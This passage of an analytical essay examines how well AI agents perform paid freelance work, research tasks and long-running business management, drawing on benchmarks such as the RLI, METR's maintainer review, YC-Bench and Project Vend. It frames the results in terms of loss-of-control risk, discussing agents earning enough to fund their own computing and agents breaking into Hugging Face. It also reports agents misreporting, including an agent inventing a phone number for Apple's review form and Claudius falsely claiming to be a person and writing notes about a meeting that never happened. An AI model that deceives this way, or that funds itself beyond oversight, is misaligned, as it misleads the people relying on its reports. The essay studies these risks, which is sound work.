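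Agents often completed much of a task without passing it. On the easiest group of tasks, Codex earned an average of 65% of the marks but passed only 38% of the tasks. Partial work might save hours for a supervisor who can finish it, but an agent working alone would be left with an unusable file.

Sun and colleagues also sorted the failures of one agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.7. In about three quarters of them, the agent had misunderstood the task or chosen a poor approach. They attribute this mostly to a lack of specialised knowledge. The agent tended to write a quick script where a professional would have used the proper software.

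The scaffold made a large difference here too. Opus 4.7 passed 13.2% of the tasks in Claude Code and 20.4% in Cursor, another coding product. A pass rate on paid work therefore measures the model and scaffold together, and the model may be able to do more with a better scaffold.

### One piece of code, two verdicts

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the judge, because each benchmark has different tasks. Researchers have to judge the same work twice to isolate that effect.

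In 2025, METR had its own staff review code that one model had written for 18 tasks and that automatic tests had also scored. It then ran a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a shared program, and the program's maintainers decide whether to merge it. METR recruited four active maintainers of three widely used software projects, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, to review 296 AI-written solutions to 95 real issues from SWE-bench Verified.

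The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each solution. They either accepted it or requested changes, and gave their main reason. METR also included 47 human-written solutions that the projects had originally merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of these.

Maintainers would accept 68% of the human solutions, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the agents' scores were 24 percentage points lower than the share of their solutions that passed the tests. Maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed.

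Some rejected solutions did not fix the problem, others fixed it but broke something else, and the rest worked but were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. The mix varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers found more solutions that passed the tests without working properly. Claude Opus 4 wrote working but poor-quality code for many tasks that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed outright, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's further gains were mostly in code quality. GPT-5's code quality was much worse than that of the Anthropic models.

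Only some of these faults would hold back an agent working for itself. A solution that does not work is useless to anyone. Bad style mostly causes trouble for whoever maintains the code later, so an agent that needs to run a program only once can ignore it. On a project lasting several months, however, the agent would have to maintain the code itself, and bad style could hold it back.

METR also estimated each model's time horizon by both standards:

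| Model | 50% horizon if tests decide | 50% horizon if maintainers decide |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

METR describes the difference for Sonnet 4.5 as roughly sevenfold. If that ratio stayed constant, it would mean a delay of about ten months at the current doubling time. But the ratios in the table range from two to almost 20, and the individual horizons are uncertain because most SWE-bench issues take people a similar amount of time, so METR had to extend the fitted curves beyond the data.

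The study provides little evidence on whether the gap is growing. The share of solutions that maintainers would merge rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the share that passed the tests, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn, the maintainers' verdicts improved faster than the test results. METR calls the evidence for a slower trend weak, and that evidence doesn't outweigh the rapid rise on the RLI.

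METR does not claim that the agents could not write acceptable code. They had one attempt each, whereas a human contributor would normally revise after reading the maintainer's comments. Better prompts might have prevented many of the complaints about style. But the maintainers had no automatic checks, and METR told them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents.

A study meant to help a company decide whether to give work to an agent would be fairer if it allowed revisions. A single attempt without comments is closer to the conditions an autonomous agent would work under, although such an agent could still review its own work before relying on it.

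### Hours and dollars

Both METR's method and the idea of an earnings benchmark assume that bigger jobs are harder. On paid work, this often fails.

The Center for AI Safety grouped RLI projects by how long they had taken the professionals and found that agents' success rate, if anything, rose slightly with length. Agents could not transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they took only minutes to finish some digital art and coding jobs that would have taken a person hours. The center did not calculate time horizons for the RLI because the curve used to calculate them fits the data so poorly.

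Mixing trades can make an agent seem to do better on longer jobs. Suppose it completes 60% of illustrations and 10% of floor plans, whatever their length. If illustrations take people 20 hours and floor plans take five, its success rate will be higher on the longer jobs. The center thinks human time is still a good guide to difficulty within some fields, including coding.

OpenAI's SWE-Lancer can score a model in dollars, and its paper's title mentions the prospect of a model earning $1 million. All its freelance jobs are software work, yet their prices did not predict success, as Kwa pointed out in his note for METR. This makes it harder to attribute the lack of a relationship between price and success to differences between kinds of work. Another explanation is that price is a poor measure of hours. The RLI result slightly weakens it, because the people who did the work reported their hours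 directly, and those hours did not predict success either.

If neither hours nor price tracks a project's difficulty, nobody can say that agents are a fixed number of doublings behind on paid work. The RLI measures the automation rate on one set of projects, and the rate could be very different on another.

Totals in dollars add further noise, because with so few successes, one expensive job can change the ranking. At the RLI's launch, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each completed five projects, worth $858 and $1,280 respectively. GPT-5 completed only four, but they were worth $1,180, more than Grok 4's five. Manus came first with $1,720, which was 1.2% of the possible $143,991, although it completed 2.5% of the projects.

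### Why the briefs are unusually complete

Most RLI projects are well specified, even though people have to score the work because no program can. The RLI is therefore not mainly a test of how agents cope with vague instructions.

The professional who completed each project also supplied its brief and files, which Mazeika and colleagues consider a guarantee that the agent has enough information to do the job. They asked the freelancers for anything missing. They also left out projects that involved talking to the client, working in a team, or waiting to see whether the result worked, as improving a site's search ranking does. Scale AI, which helped develop the index, says it chose freelance work because the projects are self-contained and come with a clear brief and price.

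Sun and colleagues were stricter still. They rejected tasks such as "Design an RPG game with monsters" because the agent's success could not be judged objectively. They accepted recreating an existing game, since a program can compare the copy with the original.

Employees seldom receive instructions this complete. A client may not know what she wants until she sees a first draft, and the freelancer has to help her work it out. Most of the agents' failures on these benchmarks were therefore on clearly described work, and the agents would probably fail more often with ordinary instructions. Even a score of 100% on the RLI would not show that an agent could handle an underspecified task, let alone choose a goal for itself.

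### Rejection and acceptance as evidence

A rejection can mean several things. Mazeika and colleagues reviewed the written reasons from about 400 evaluations of the launch agents:

| Problem | Share of AI deliverables |
|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% |
| Corrupted, empty or unusable files | 17.6% |
| Inconsistencies between files | 14.8% |

Some deliverables had more than one problem. The damaged files may be weak evidence about ability, because an agent might design a good building and save it in a format nobody can open. But an agent that submits an empty file has also failed to check its work, which matters a lot when nobody is supervising. Incomplete work was often obvious, as with an eight-second video for a client who had asked for eight minutes.

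Poor quality is the most subjective category. METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of the human solutions that their own projects had once merged, which suggests how much opinions vary. They also rated about 85% of those solutions as at least four fifths of the way to being acceptable, so most of the disagreement was about finishing touches. Differences in taste alone are unlikely to explain why agents failed 97.5% of RLI projects at launch, since evaluators described some of the drawings as childlike.

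Acceptance can mislead as well. One RLI project required a redesigned bathroom, with a floor plan and realistic renders (pictures produced from a 3D model). GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed and had no surface textures. Only an evaluator who opened the 3D model would have noticed. As agents get better at making work look finished, a judge with 20 minutes per project may accept more than a client who has to build the bathroom.

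### Could an agent live on its earnings?

Earnings are an appealing measure of autonomy because an agent that covers its own costs no longer needs outside funding. To cover those costs, the agent has to do more than complete projects.

If an agent spends c dollars on every project and receives v dollars for each one the client accepts, it breaks even when its success rate is:

p = c / v

If the agent spent the full $150 per project that the Center for AI Safety allowed for Fable 5, and earned the average RLI price of $633 for each success, it would need to succeed on 24% of projects to break even. The six projects that Manus completed at launch were worth about $287 each, and at that price the break-even rate would be 52%. Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of projects, below both rates. Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%, which is between them if its limit was the same. Many projects will have cost less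 than the limit, so the true break-even rates are probably lower.

The calculation leaves out much of what a freelancer does. In the benchmark, the agent receives work automatically, and a failure costs only the computing. On a real platform, it would have to set up an account and a way to receive money, find clients, persuade them to hire it, and maintain its reputation despite failing more than half of its projects.

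An agent's income also depends on the market, so it could rise or fall without any change in the agent's abilities. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance services is shifting and that AI-related projects have larger budgets. If thousands of copies of an agent offered the same logo designs, the price of a logo would drop. The RLI keeps each project's original price, which makes its scores comparable over time but less realistic as a forecast of income.

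People may also give help that isn't visible in the final result. Kapoor and colleagues' agent got its iPhone app past Apple's reviewers, who had not agreed to take part in an experiment and had their own reasons to refuse bad submissions. Writing the app cost $25 in computing, while repeatedly checking on the review cost about $975. A person had to step in once, when the agent lost track of its login details, and the agent invented a phone number for the review form. Apple's acceptance is therefore good evidence that the agent could produce an app and get it through a real approval process, but not that it did so honestly or could have done so entirely alone.

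### Accepted work and autonomy risk

High scores on paid work would make it more plausible that an AI could earn enough to keep paying for its own computing, which is one part of the loss-of-control scenarios. Doing work that people willingly pay for also attracts less attention than theft. The rise from six projects to 99 in about a year is therefore relevant to autonomy risk, even though the projects themselves are harmless.

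Low scores are much less reassuring. In July 2026, the best published score on the RLI was 15.8%, and that same month OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The agents ran on different models from the one that scored 15.8%, but their attack didn't require them to make floor plans or animated advertisements, as RLI tasks do. The RLI also excludes back-end development (programming the parts of a service that users don't see), which is much closer to the skills the agents used.

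A maintainer can also reject working code because it is hard to read, but an agent breaking into a server only needs the code to work, perhaps just once. The longer horizon that METR measured with tests may be the better guide to short, destructive actions. The shorter one is more relevant to activities that depend on other people's continued approval, such as holding a job or keeping clients.

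## Research tasks and judgement without clear feedback

Research is usually slower to judge than a bathroom design, which a client can look at and decide within minutes whether to pay for. A researcher may not learn for months whether a question was worth studying, and an experiment can fail because the idea was wrong or only because the code had a bug. An agent following its own plans for weeks would often have to wait similarly long for feedback. If training on gradable tasks leaves agents weak at other work, research is a good place to look for that weakness.

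### Designing evaluations and judging arguments

Newsroom America describes two of the judgement tasks in METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR researchers scored the designs. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments.

When a model is asked to design an evaluation, it has to decide which ability matters and what counts as success. On an ordinary benchmark task, someone at METR has already made both decisions. The model also can't run a test to find out whether it chose well. A design can look sensible and still contain a shortcut that makes it worthless. Specialists miss such faults too, and METR had to remove or revise 68 of its original 170 tasks.

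According to Newsroom America, METR employees did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The same article quotes METR as saying that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at evaluation design, whereas models a year ago were "clearly below the bar". Both statements could be true if the bar is lower than usefulness, since a design might be competent but not one METR would pay to run.

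Models have apparently improved at a task that no program scores, which is some evidence against the strongest version of the selection argument. But two verbal grades a year apart don't give a growth rate to compare with the time-horizon trend. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

Models performed worse than humans at judging the philosophical arguments, a task that requires recognising good work rather than producing it. No program can decide whether an argument is good, so the models' judgements have to be compared with people's ratings. METR also used a dataset of conceptual arguments when it tested Opus 5.5 in September, along with a version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Speedrun results can be compared largely by training time, but a low score on the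 arguments could mean either that the model judges badly or that it disagrees with the people who supplied the ratings.

Extra attempts are also less valuable when an agent judges finished work poorly. If each design has a 10% chance of being useful, an agent that writes 20 has an 88% chance of at least one success, as in the earlier example. But it still has to recognise a useful design, because picking one at random succeeds only 10% of the time. On a task with a clear test, the agent can find a successful attempt by running the test on each one.

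### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

OpenAI has data on a much larger body of work, the requests its own research staff make to coding agents. The estimates it published in November 2026, mentioned earlier, come from these requests. Between March and October, the agents' unaided success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

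OpenAI explained in its September post that it used an AI agent to classify whether each task had succeeded, and that it sorted tasks by the estimated time a human would need. Nobody timed a person doing the same tasks. OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes and any data point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Naam notes that OpenAI updated its methodology for the November figures, so some details may have changed.

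Excluding uncertain outcomes probably removes much judgement work, because it can take a long time to learn whether such work succeeded. It could also change the success rate considerably. Suppose the outcome is uncertain for 30 tasks out of 100, and the agent succeeds on 32 of the other 70 (46%). Its true success rate across all 100 could be anywhere from 32%, if it failed all the uncertain tasks, to 62%, if it completed them all.

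The classifier may also overlook mistakes and count too many tasks as complete. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that apparently finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

Human help matters on the longer tasks. OpenAI found that, in the six months before its September post, people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. The November estimates count only unaided successes, so they are more relevant to an agent acting alone.

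The researchers also choose what to delegate, and their choices can change the success rate even if the agents stay the same. For example, if agents succeed on 60% of routine tasks and 20% of difficult ones, their overall rate is 30% when a quarter of the requests are routine and 50% when three quarters are. OpenAI warned that changes in delegation could explain part of the improvement, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026).

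The figures could also understate how much the agents had improved. In September, OpenAI said that its researchers were increasingly delegating higher-level and longer tasks, and they may also have been choosing harder tasks within each range of lengths.

Success rates varied widely by type of work. The table combines rates from OpenAI, TechRadar and Infobae with two from a Russian-language news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some categories are broader than others.

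| Kind of work | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running trained models) | 25% |

The order of agents' strengths is nearly the reverse of what we would expect if they were best at whatever a program can check. Inference code would then be near the top, because a program can test whether the new code gives the right output and how fast it runs, and communication would be near the bottom, since people disagree about what makes a report clear.

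Other differences between these kinds of work could explain the order. Answering a technical question may take a few minutes, while inference code has to fit into a large existing system, so task length and context could both matter. A classifier may also be more likely to approve a plausible explanation than code that has to run. The selection argument is mainly about how fast agents improve, so one set of rates can't refute it, but ease of checking is not the only factor in which research work agents can do.

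Building training and evaluation environments, at 29%, is closest to METR's design task. An environment needs a task and a way to score it, and a developer who gets the scoring wrong may train a model to exploit the mistake.

### A time horizon from two success rates

METR's success curve can turn OpenAI's October figures into rough time horizons. In terms of log-odds, the curve is:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = b (log₂ h − log₂ t)

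The symbols mean the same as before, with h as the 50% horizon and b as the slope. Suppose the typical task takes three hours in the shorter group and six in the longer one. The calculation then has three steps:

1. The log-odds are −0.16 for a 46% success rate and −0.62 for 35%. Six hours is one doubling of three, so the slope is 0.46.
2. The 50% horizon is 0.16 / 0.46 = 0.35 doublings below three hours, which is about 2.3 hours.
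3. The 80% horizon is another 1.386 / 0.46 = 3.0 doublings below that, or about 17 minutes.

The same calculation for March gives a steeper slope of 0.69, and the two horizons grow at very different rates:

| Horizon | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54 minutes | 2.3 hours | 2.6-fold |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 17 minutes | 1.3-fold |

On METR's current trend, the horizon would double every 3.6 months and grow about 3.9-fold over those seven months. The 50% horizon in the table doubles about every five months. With the fixed slope of 0.6 used earlier, the same success rates implied a doubling every three to four months, so whether OpenAI's agents appear to keep up with the benchmark trend depends on the assumed slope.

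The 80% horizon is especially uncertain because it is far shorter than the tasks used to calculate it, which all take at least two hours. If the October success rate on the shorter tasks had been 50% instead of 46%, the 80% horizon would have been 38 minutes instead of 17.

Failures unrelated to task length also distort the time horizon. Suppose 15% of requests are impossible because the instructions are too ambiguous or the tools are broken. Agents would then have succeeded on 54% of the feasible tasks in the shorter group and 41% in the longer one. For feasible tasks alone, the 50% horizon would be about 3.7 hours and the 80% horizon about 36 minutes, which is double the 80% horizon for all requests.

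An agent working alone would still face ambiguous instructions and broken tools, so the shorter horizon may be more realistic for replacing an employee. But an agent that chose its own goals would have fewer instructions to misunderstand.

### Naam's gap of 33 to 41 times

Naam argues that time horizons based on benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. He puts the horizon at 80% success at about nine minutes for work inside Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an increase to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and faulty tools. The benchmark-based estimates are about six hours (41 times the Google figure) and nine hours (33 times the OpenAI figure).

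Naam derived both of these longer horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. METR did not measure either horizon. Among the models METR has tested, a rise of about five points on the index corresponds to a doubling of the 80% horizon. An error of five points would therefore double or halve his ratios.

The longest 80% horizon he cites from METR's own chart is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. That is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes, although the comparison is between one company's model and another company's work. METR's measurements are also weakest for long tasks. In the January 2026 suite, METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

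METR and OpenAI may also measure human time differently. METR's times come from skilled people who are new to a project. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the company's code, an hour in those estimates represents more work than an hour in METR's. Naam acknowledges this problem and says experts may be up to ten times faster. Dividing by ten would reduce his ratios to about three and four.

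In METR's trial on its own code, maintainers' fixes took between five and 20 minutes, about as long as the tasks at Naam's horizons. Outside contractors took roughly five to 18 times as long. At that rate, a task that takes an OpenAI insider 16 minutes would take a newcomer between 80 minutes and nearly five hours. Naam's 33-fold ratio would fall to between two and seven, and his 41-fold ratio to between two and eight.

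At METR's current doubling time, a 33-fold gap amounts to 18 months of progress, while a threefold gap amounts to less than six months. But the correction applies only if the companies estimated how long an insider would take, and OpenAI's description refers only to "a human".

The tasks also differ in whether they are known to be possible. METR can only time a task that someone completes, so any task with a measured time is possible. A researcher may ask an agent for something that no colleague could do, and nobody knows how often OpenAI's own staff would have failed on the same requests. Naam's adjustment for unsolvable requests already covers some of this difference, so applying it again would count the same failures twice.

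Some gap probably remains after these corrections. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI found its models do worse on tasks assigned by employees than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite. But the ratio of 33 reflects differences in human expertise and task selection, and error in converting index points into hours, as well as messiness.

Naam also claims that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose slowly between June and October. The March and October success rates also suggest this, although the difference is much smaller at 50%. A growing gap would be a bigger problem for the constant-gap view than a large ratio would. But the data cover less than a year at one company, and researchers may have given the agents harder work as they came to trust them. Google has published figures for only one period, and Naam says Anthropic has not released comparable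 data.

### Good engineering and few new ideas

Agents can improve a research result without contributing a new idea. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 36 tasks, such as making a program run faster or improving a small model. Each agent was given an objective, a working but deliberately poor starting version, and two to 12 hours. A program scored the result from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the starting version and an expert's solution. The agents could also get scores while working, so they had far more feedback than most researchers do.

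Every model attempted every task three times. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average score, at 0.739. The gap between the best and worst models was 0.237 on average scores but 0.122 when only each model's best attempt counted. The weaker models could often find a good solution but did so less reliably.

To see where agents ran into trouble, Li and colleagues also scored three parts of the process:

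| Part of the process | What raises the score | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Solution framing | Finding a strong solution early | 0.473 to 0.612 |
| Execution | Making changes that run and give correct results | 0.880 to 0.967 |
| Feedback control | Keeping good results and recovering from setbacks | 0.772 to 0.928 |

Framing scores tend to be lower than the others because they include the early part of a run, before an agent has had much time to improve anything. The low scores therefore do not by themselves show that agents choose poor directions. Differences between kinds of task are more informative. When developing models, agents almost always produced something that ran (0.985 for execution) but were worse at keeping their progress (0.743 for feedback control).

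Notes from earlier attempts usually improved an agent's next solution to the same task, but they could also pass on a wrong conclusion or keep the agent using a mediocre approach. When agents used experience from other tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average score rose by 0.093 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell by 0.017. An agent working alone for months would also depend on its own notes, and nobody would be there to correct them.

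Li and colleagues then used AI judges to look for original methods in each model's best solution to each task. Only three of the 252 solutions qualified. The rest mainly adapted or combined known techniques, and Li and colleagues concluded that the agents were more like "engineering optimizers" than fully autonomous researchers.

The agents had plenty of feedback, so a lack of it can't explain this result. But the tasks rewarded higher scores, not originality, and adapting a known technique is often the quickest way to raise a score. Human experts might have done the same. The result matters less for autonomy risk than for research, since an agent trying to steal money or copy itself doesn't need an original method if an old one works.

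OpenAI's staff also seem to rate agents more highly for engineering than for ideas. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 researchers in an internal poll would rather work with the latest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. Yet the researchers who worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, said that all the central ideas came from people. Some also said that agents lacked "research taste".

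For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 18 November, pretraining researchers said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still attributed every idea they named to people.

These accounts depend on memory, and it is hard to divide the credit for an idea that came out of a conversation. Agents also had few chances to set the direction of research. In September, OpenAI found that high-level planning made up very little of the agents' output, because researchers rarely delegated it.

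## What agents do with an open goal over days and months

When an agent runs a business, most of its job is high-level planning. The owner sets a broad aim, such as making a profit, and the agent has to decide what to sell, how much to charge and when to change strategy. It may take weeks to find out whether a decision was right.

### Real shops and simulated companies

Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that evaluates AI systems for safety, has given agents this job in both real and simulated businesses. Its best-known experiment is a small shop in Anthropic's office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, in which a Claude Sonnet 3.7 agent nicknamed Claudius ran the shop for about a month in 2025 and lost money. Claudius was the owner according to its prompt, which included an instruction to "generate profits" and a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below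 zero. It could search the web, keep notes, change prices and chat with customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Andon Labs staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee and played the wholesaler without telling the agent.

The second report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), covers a longer phase with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Claudius now had customer records, a reminder tool and a display of what each item cost. Anthropic also added a chief executive agent, Seymour Cash, and another agent to design merchandise. The business now rarely had a loss-making week, and it expanded to New York and London. People still had to approve purchases, deliver goods and resolve the agents' problems with customers.

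Kapoor and colleagues count Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, as the third phase. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card. Luna manages two human employees. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post on Andon Market's site, Luna writes that it makes most decisions without human input and asks "the Board" when it gets stuck, though nobody outside the company has verified this.

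In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs a simulated vending machine for a year, and its score is its final bank balance. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the simulation includes dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) simulates a startup instead. The agent has eight employees and takes contracts from six clients. About a third of the clients are adversarial. After the agent accepts a job from one of them, the work at least triples, so the agent will almost certainly miss the deadline and pay a penalty.

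In the AI Village, which AI Digest has run since April 2025, agents work on broader goals, such as raising money for charity or organising an event. Each agent has its own computer, and they share a group chat.

| Experiment | Instruction | Length | Human help | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, phase one (2025) | Generate profits | About a month | Restocking and supplies | Lost money |
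| Project Vend, phase two (2025) | Run the shop profitably | Months | Approving purchases, deliveries, rescues | Few loss-making weeks by the end |
| Andon Market (2026) | Make a profit, spending under $100,000 | Three-year lease | Lease, permits, two shop workers, advice | About $13,000 in the red early on |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Maximise the bank balance | One simulated year | None during a run | Best average of $15,515, from $500 |
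| YC-Bench (April 2026) | Maximise funds and prestige, avoid bankruptcy | One simulated year | None during a run | Three of 12 models averaged over $1 million, from $200,000 |
| AI Village | Various broad goals | Since April 2025 | Mostly setting up | Word games and a newsletter, but many unproductive loops |

The Vending-Bench 2 figure is GPT-6 Astra's average over five runs, as of 23 September 2026. Claude Opus 5 came second with $11,182. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged just over $8,000, so the best profit roughly doubled in seven months.

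### Choosing subgoals

Agents were better at carrying out individual tasks than at deciding which tasks mattered. In phase one, Claudius quickly found suppliers of Dutch chocolate milk, and it started taking pre-orders when an employee suggested them. But when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, it only said it would keep the request in mind. It also kept selling Coke Zero for $3 beside a fridge where employees could get the same drink for free.

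Luna, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, got Andon Market ready for opening day but failed to schedule any staff, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). Early on, it had spent about $15,000 on stock and sold $2,000 worth. Axel Backlund, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Good Morning America that Luna could do a shopkeeper's individual tasks, but that making a profit might need "something more strategic".

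YC-Bench particularly rewards concentrating on a few clients. Each completed job increases that client's trust and slightly reduces the others'. As a client's trust grows, its later jobs require less work, by up to half. The best models concentrated on one or two clients early and were clearly ahead after about 60 simulated days. Most models spread their work across many clients and never gained much trust, while their wage bill grew with every job. Only five of the 12 models made a profit on average.

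Andon Market's losses are weaker evidence about subgoals than they seem. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed a report in September that the shop had no customers and was still losing money fast. Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles* reports Luna's estimate that the shop needs about $500 a day to break even. Half of that is rent, and Luna did not negotiate the lease. No human shopkeeper has tried to make a profit under the same terms, and the founders never expected the shop to be lucrative.

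### Keeping to a plan after losing the context

A year of running a business produces far more text than a model can process at once. In YC-Bench, the agent sees only its last 20 turns, plus a scratchpad it can rewrite at any time. A dishonest client offers attractive pay and looks like any other until its jobs fail. An agent that has no record of those failures is likely to accept the client's next offer.

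This is why He and colleagues call use of the scratchpad the strongest predictor of success. They give no statistic for the claim, but it can be roughly checked against their published averages. Across the 12 models, the rank correlation between how often a model wrote notes and its final funds is 0.66, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation is 0.57 for the number of commands per turn and 0.32 for how often a model inspected jobs relative to how many it accepted. Note-writing has the highest correlation, but with only 12 models, the difference between it and commands per turn means little.

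Notes were probably useful for more than storage. Agents could look up each client's successes and failures at any time, and the prompt included advice to do so. By writing a note such as "never accept jobs from this client", an agent turned that record into a rule it saw on every turn. Yet two thirds of the runs had no such blacklist.

Agents did not always follow the good rules they wrote. Only two models wrote notes more often than Claude Sonnet 4.6, yet it went bankrupt in two of its three runs. In one run, it resolved on turn 7 to do one job at a time, then accepted four on turn 8. It averaged about seven jobs at once, which divided its employees' time so much that many jobs missed their deadlines. This was partly due to the prompt, which included an instruction to run several jobs concurrently when possible. Opus 4.6 rewrote its notes about 34 times per run and mostly followed them,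 though in one run it accepted a job from a client it had already blacklisted.

A longer memory does not reliably solve the problem. He et al. tested four models with 30, 40 or 50 turns of history instead of the original 20. Three did best with 30 and one with 20, and all four got worse beyond their best setting. In *Vending-Bench*, an earlier version of Andon Labs' simulation, Backlund and Petersson (2025) also found no clear link between when an agent broke down and when its context window (the text a model can process at once) filled up.

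Claudius had a similar problem in the real shop. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for its employee discount, Claudius said it would eliminate discount codes, then offered them again within days. In phase two, Anthropic made Claudius check prices and delivery times before answering each product request. Anthropic considers this one of the most effective changes it made.

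### Noticing that a plan has failed

He and colleagues attribute 47% of YC-Bench bankruptcies to adversarial clients that agents failed to detect. Their published breakdown classifies failed jobs, not bankruptcies, so the basis for the figure is unclear. At most 15 of the 36 runs ended in bankruptcy, so 47% would be at most about seven companies.

The evidence that models struggled to spot these clients is stronger. Adversarial clients offered 32% of the jobs on the market, and half the models accepted their jobs at a higher rate than that. Gemini 3 Flash repeated the same four commands every turn and took 12 adversarial jobs, all of which failed. It still finished with an average of $394,000 because it completed enough other work to cover the losses.

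Agents could notice a problem and still fail to act on it. Grok 4.20 wrote in its notes that it had one month of money left. With six days left, it accepted a job from a client whose previous jobs had all failed. It left another job unfinished for 81 days without cancelling it. Trinh and colleagues saw the same pattern in Opus 4.6 on much shorter tasks.

Adding a second agent may help, and a critic agent reportedly improved results on the Remote Labor Index. In Project Vend, the results were mixed. After a second agent, Seymour Cash, became chief executive, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which also cost the shop money. Anthropic points out that Cash and Claudius ran on the same model and shared many of its blind spots.

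Agents can also recover from an error without correctly identifying its cause. In phase one, Claudius began claiming to be a person and promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer. When employees objected, it tried to contact Anthropic's security team. It then wrote notes about a meeting that never took place, in which security had explained the episode as an April Fool's joke, and went back to normal. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode or how it ended.

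### Knowing when to stop

The simulations barely test this ability. Each run ends after a year or at bankruptcy, and no agent gains anything by deciding that it has earned enough. The YC-Bench prompt even instructed agents to always have active tasks.

The real shop provides an example of agents failing to stop. Anthropic staff sometimes arrived in the morning to find that Claudius and Cash had been chatting all night. In one exchange, the two congratulated each other on 12 hours and 47 minutes of progress, and both kept replying even as each sent a series of supposedly final messages declaring the work complete.

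Every model that Backlund and Petersson tested in 2025 derailed in some runs, for example because the agent misread a delivery schedule or fell into a "meltdown" loop. Agents rarely recovered. These results predate most current models, and Kapoor and colleagues report that agents in the AI Village improved markedly in late 2025 and could keep working on a goal for weeks. They still hallucinated and got caught in unproductive loops.

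### How much of the plan came from people

The agents had help organising their work. The YC-Bench prompt lists the steps of every turn in order, from choosing a job to advancing the clock. It also includes an instruction to save reusable rules and a warning that some clients are unreliable. An agent that had to discover all this for itself would probably do worse. Anthropic's mandatory checks likewise gave Claudius a routine that it had not developed in phase one.

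This objection matters more for judging the model than for judging the danger. Instructions are short texts that an agent could copy as easily as its notes, so once somebody has written a good routine for running a vending machine, every later agent can use it. But the routine covers only the situations its author expected, and an agent pursuing its own project would have to write new routines.

Simulated customers are a more serious limitation, because real ones keep inventing new tricks. Claudius believed an employee's unsupported claim about how colleagues had voted on a name for the chief executive, then announced that a different employee had been elected to the post. The agents nearly signed a contract for onions that would have broken a 1958 US law against trading onion futures. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports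 that when Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters test the system, it ordered a PlayStation 5 and a live fish and ran out of money. Many of these customers were trying to make the agents fail, so the experiments may exaggerate how often an ordinary shop would have such trouble, but an agent operating against people's wishes would face determined opponents.

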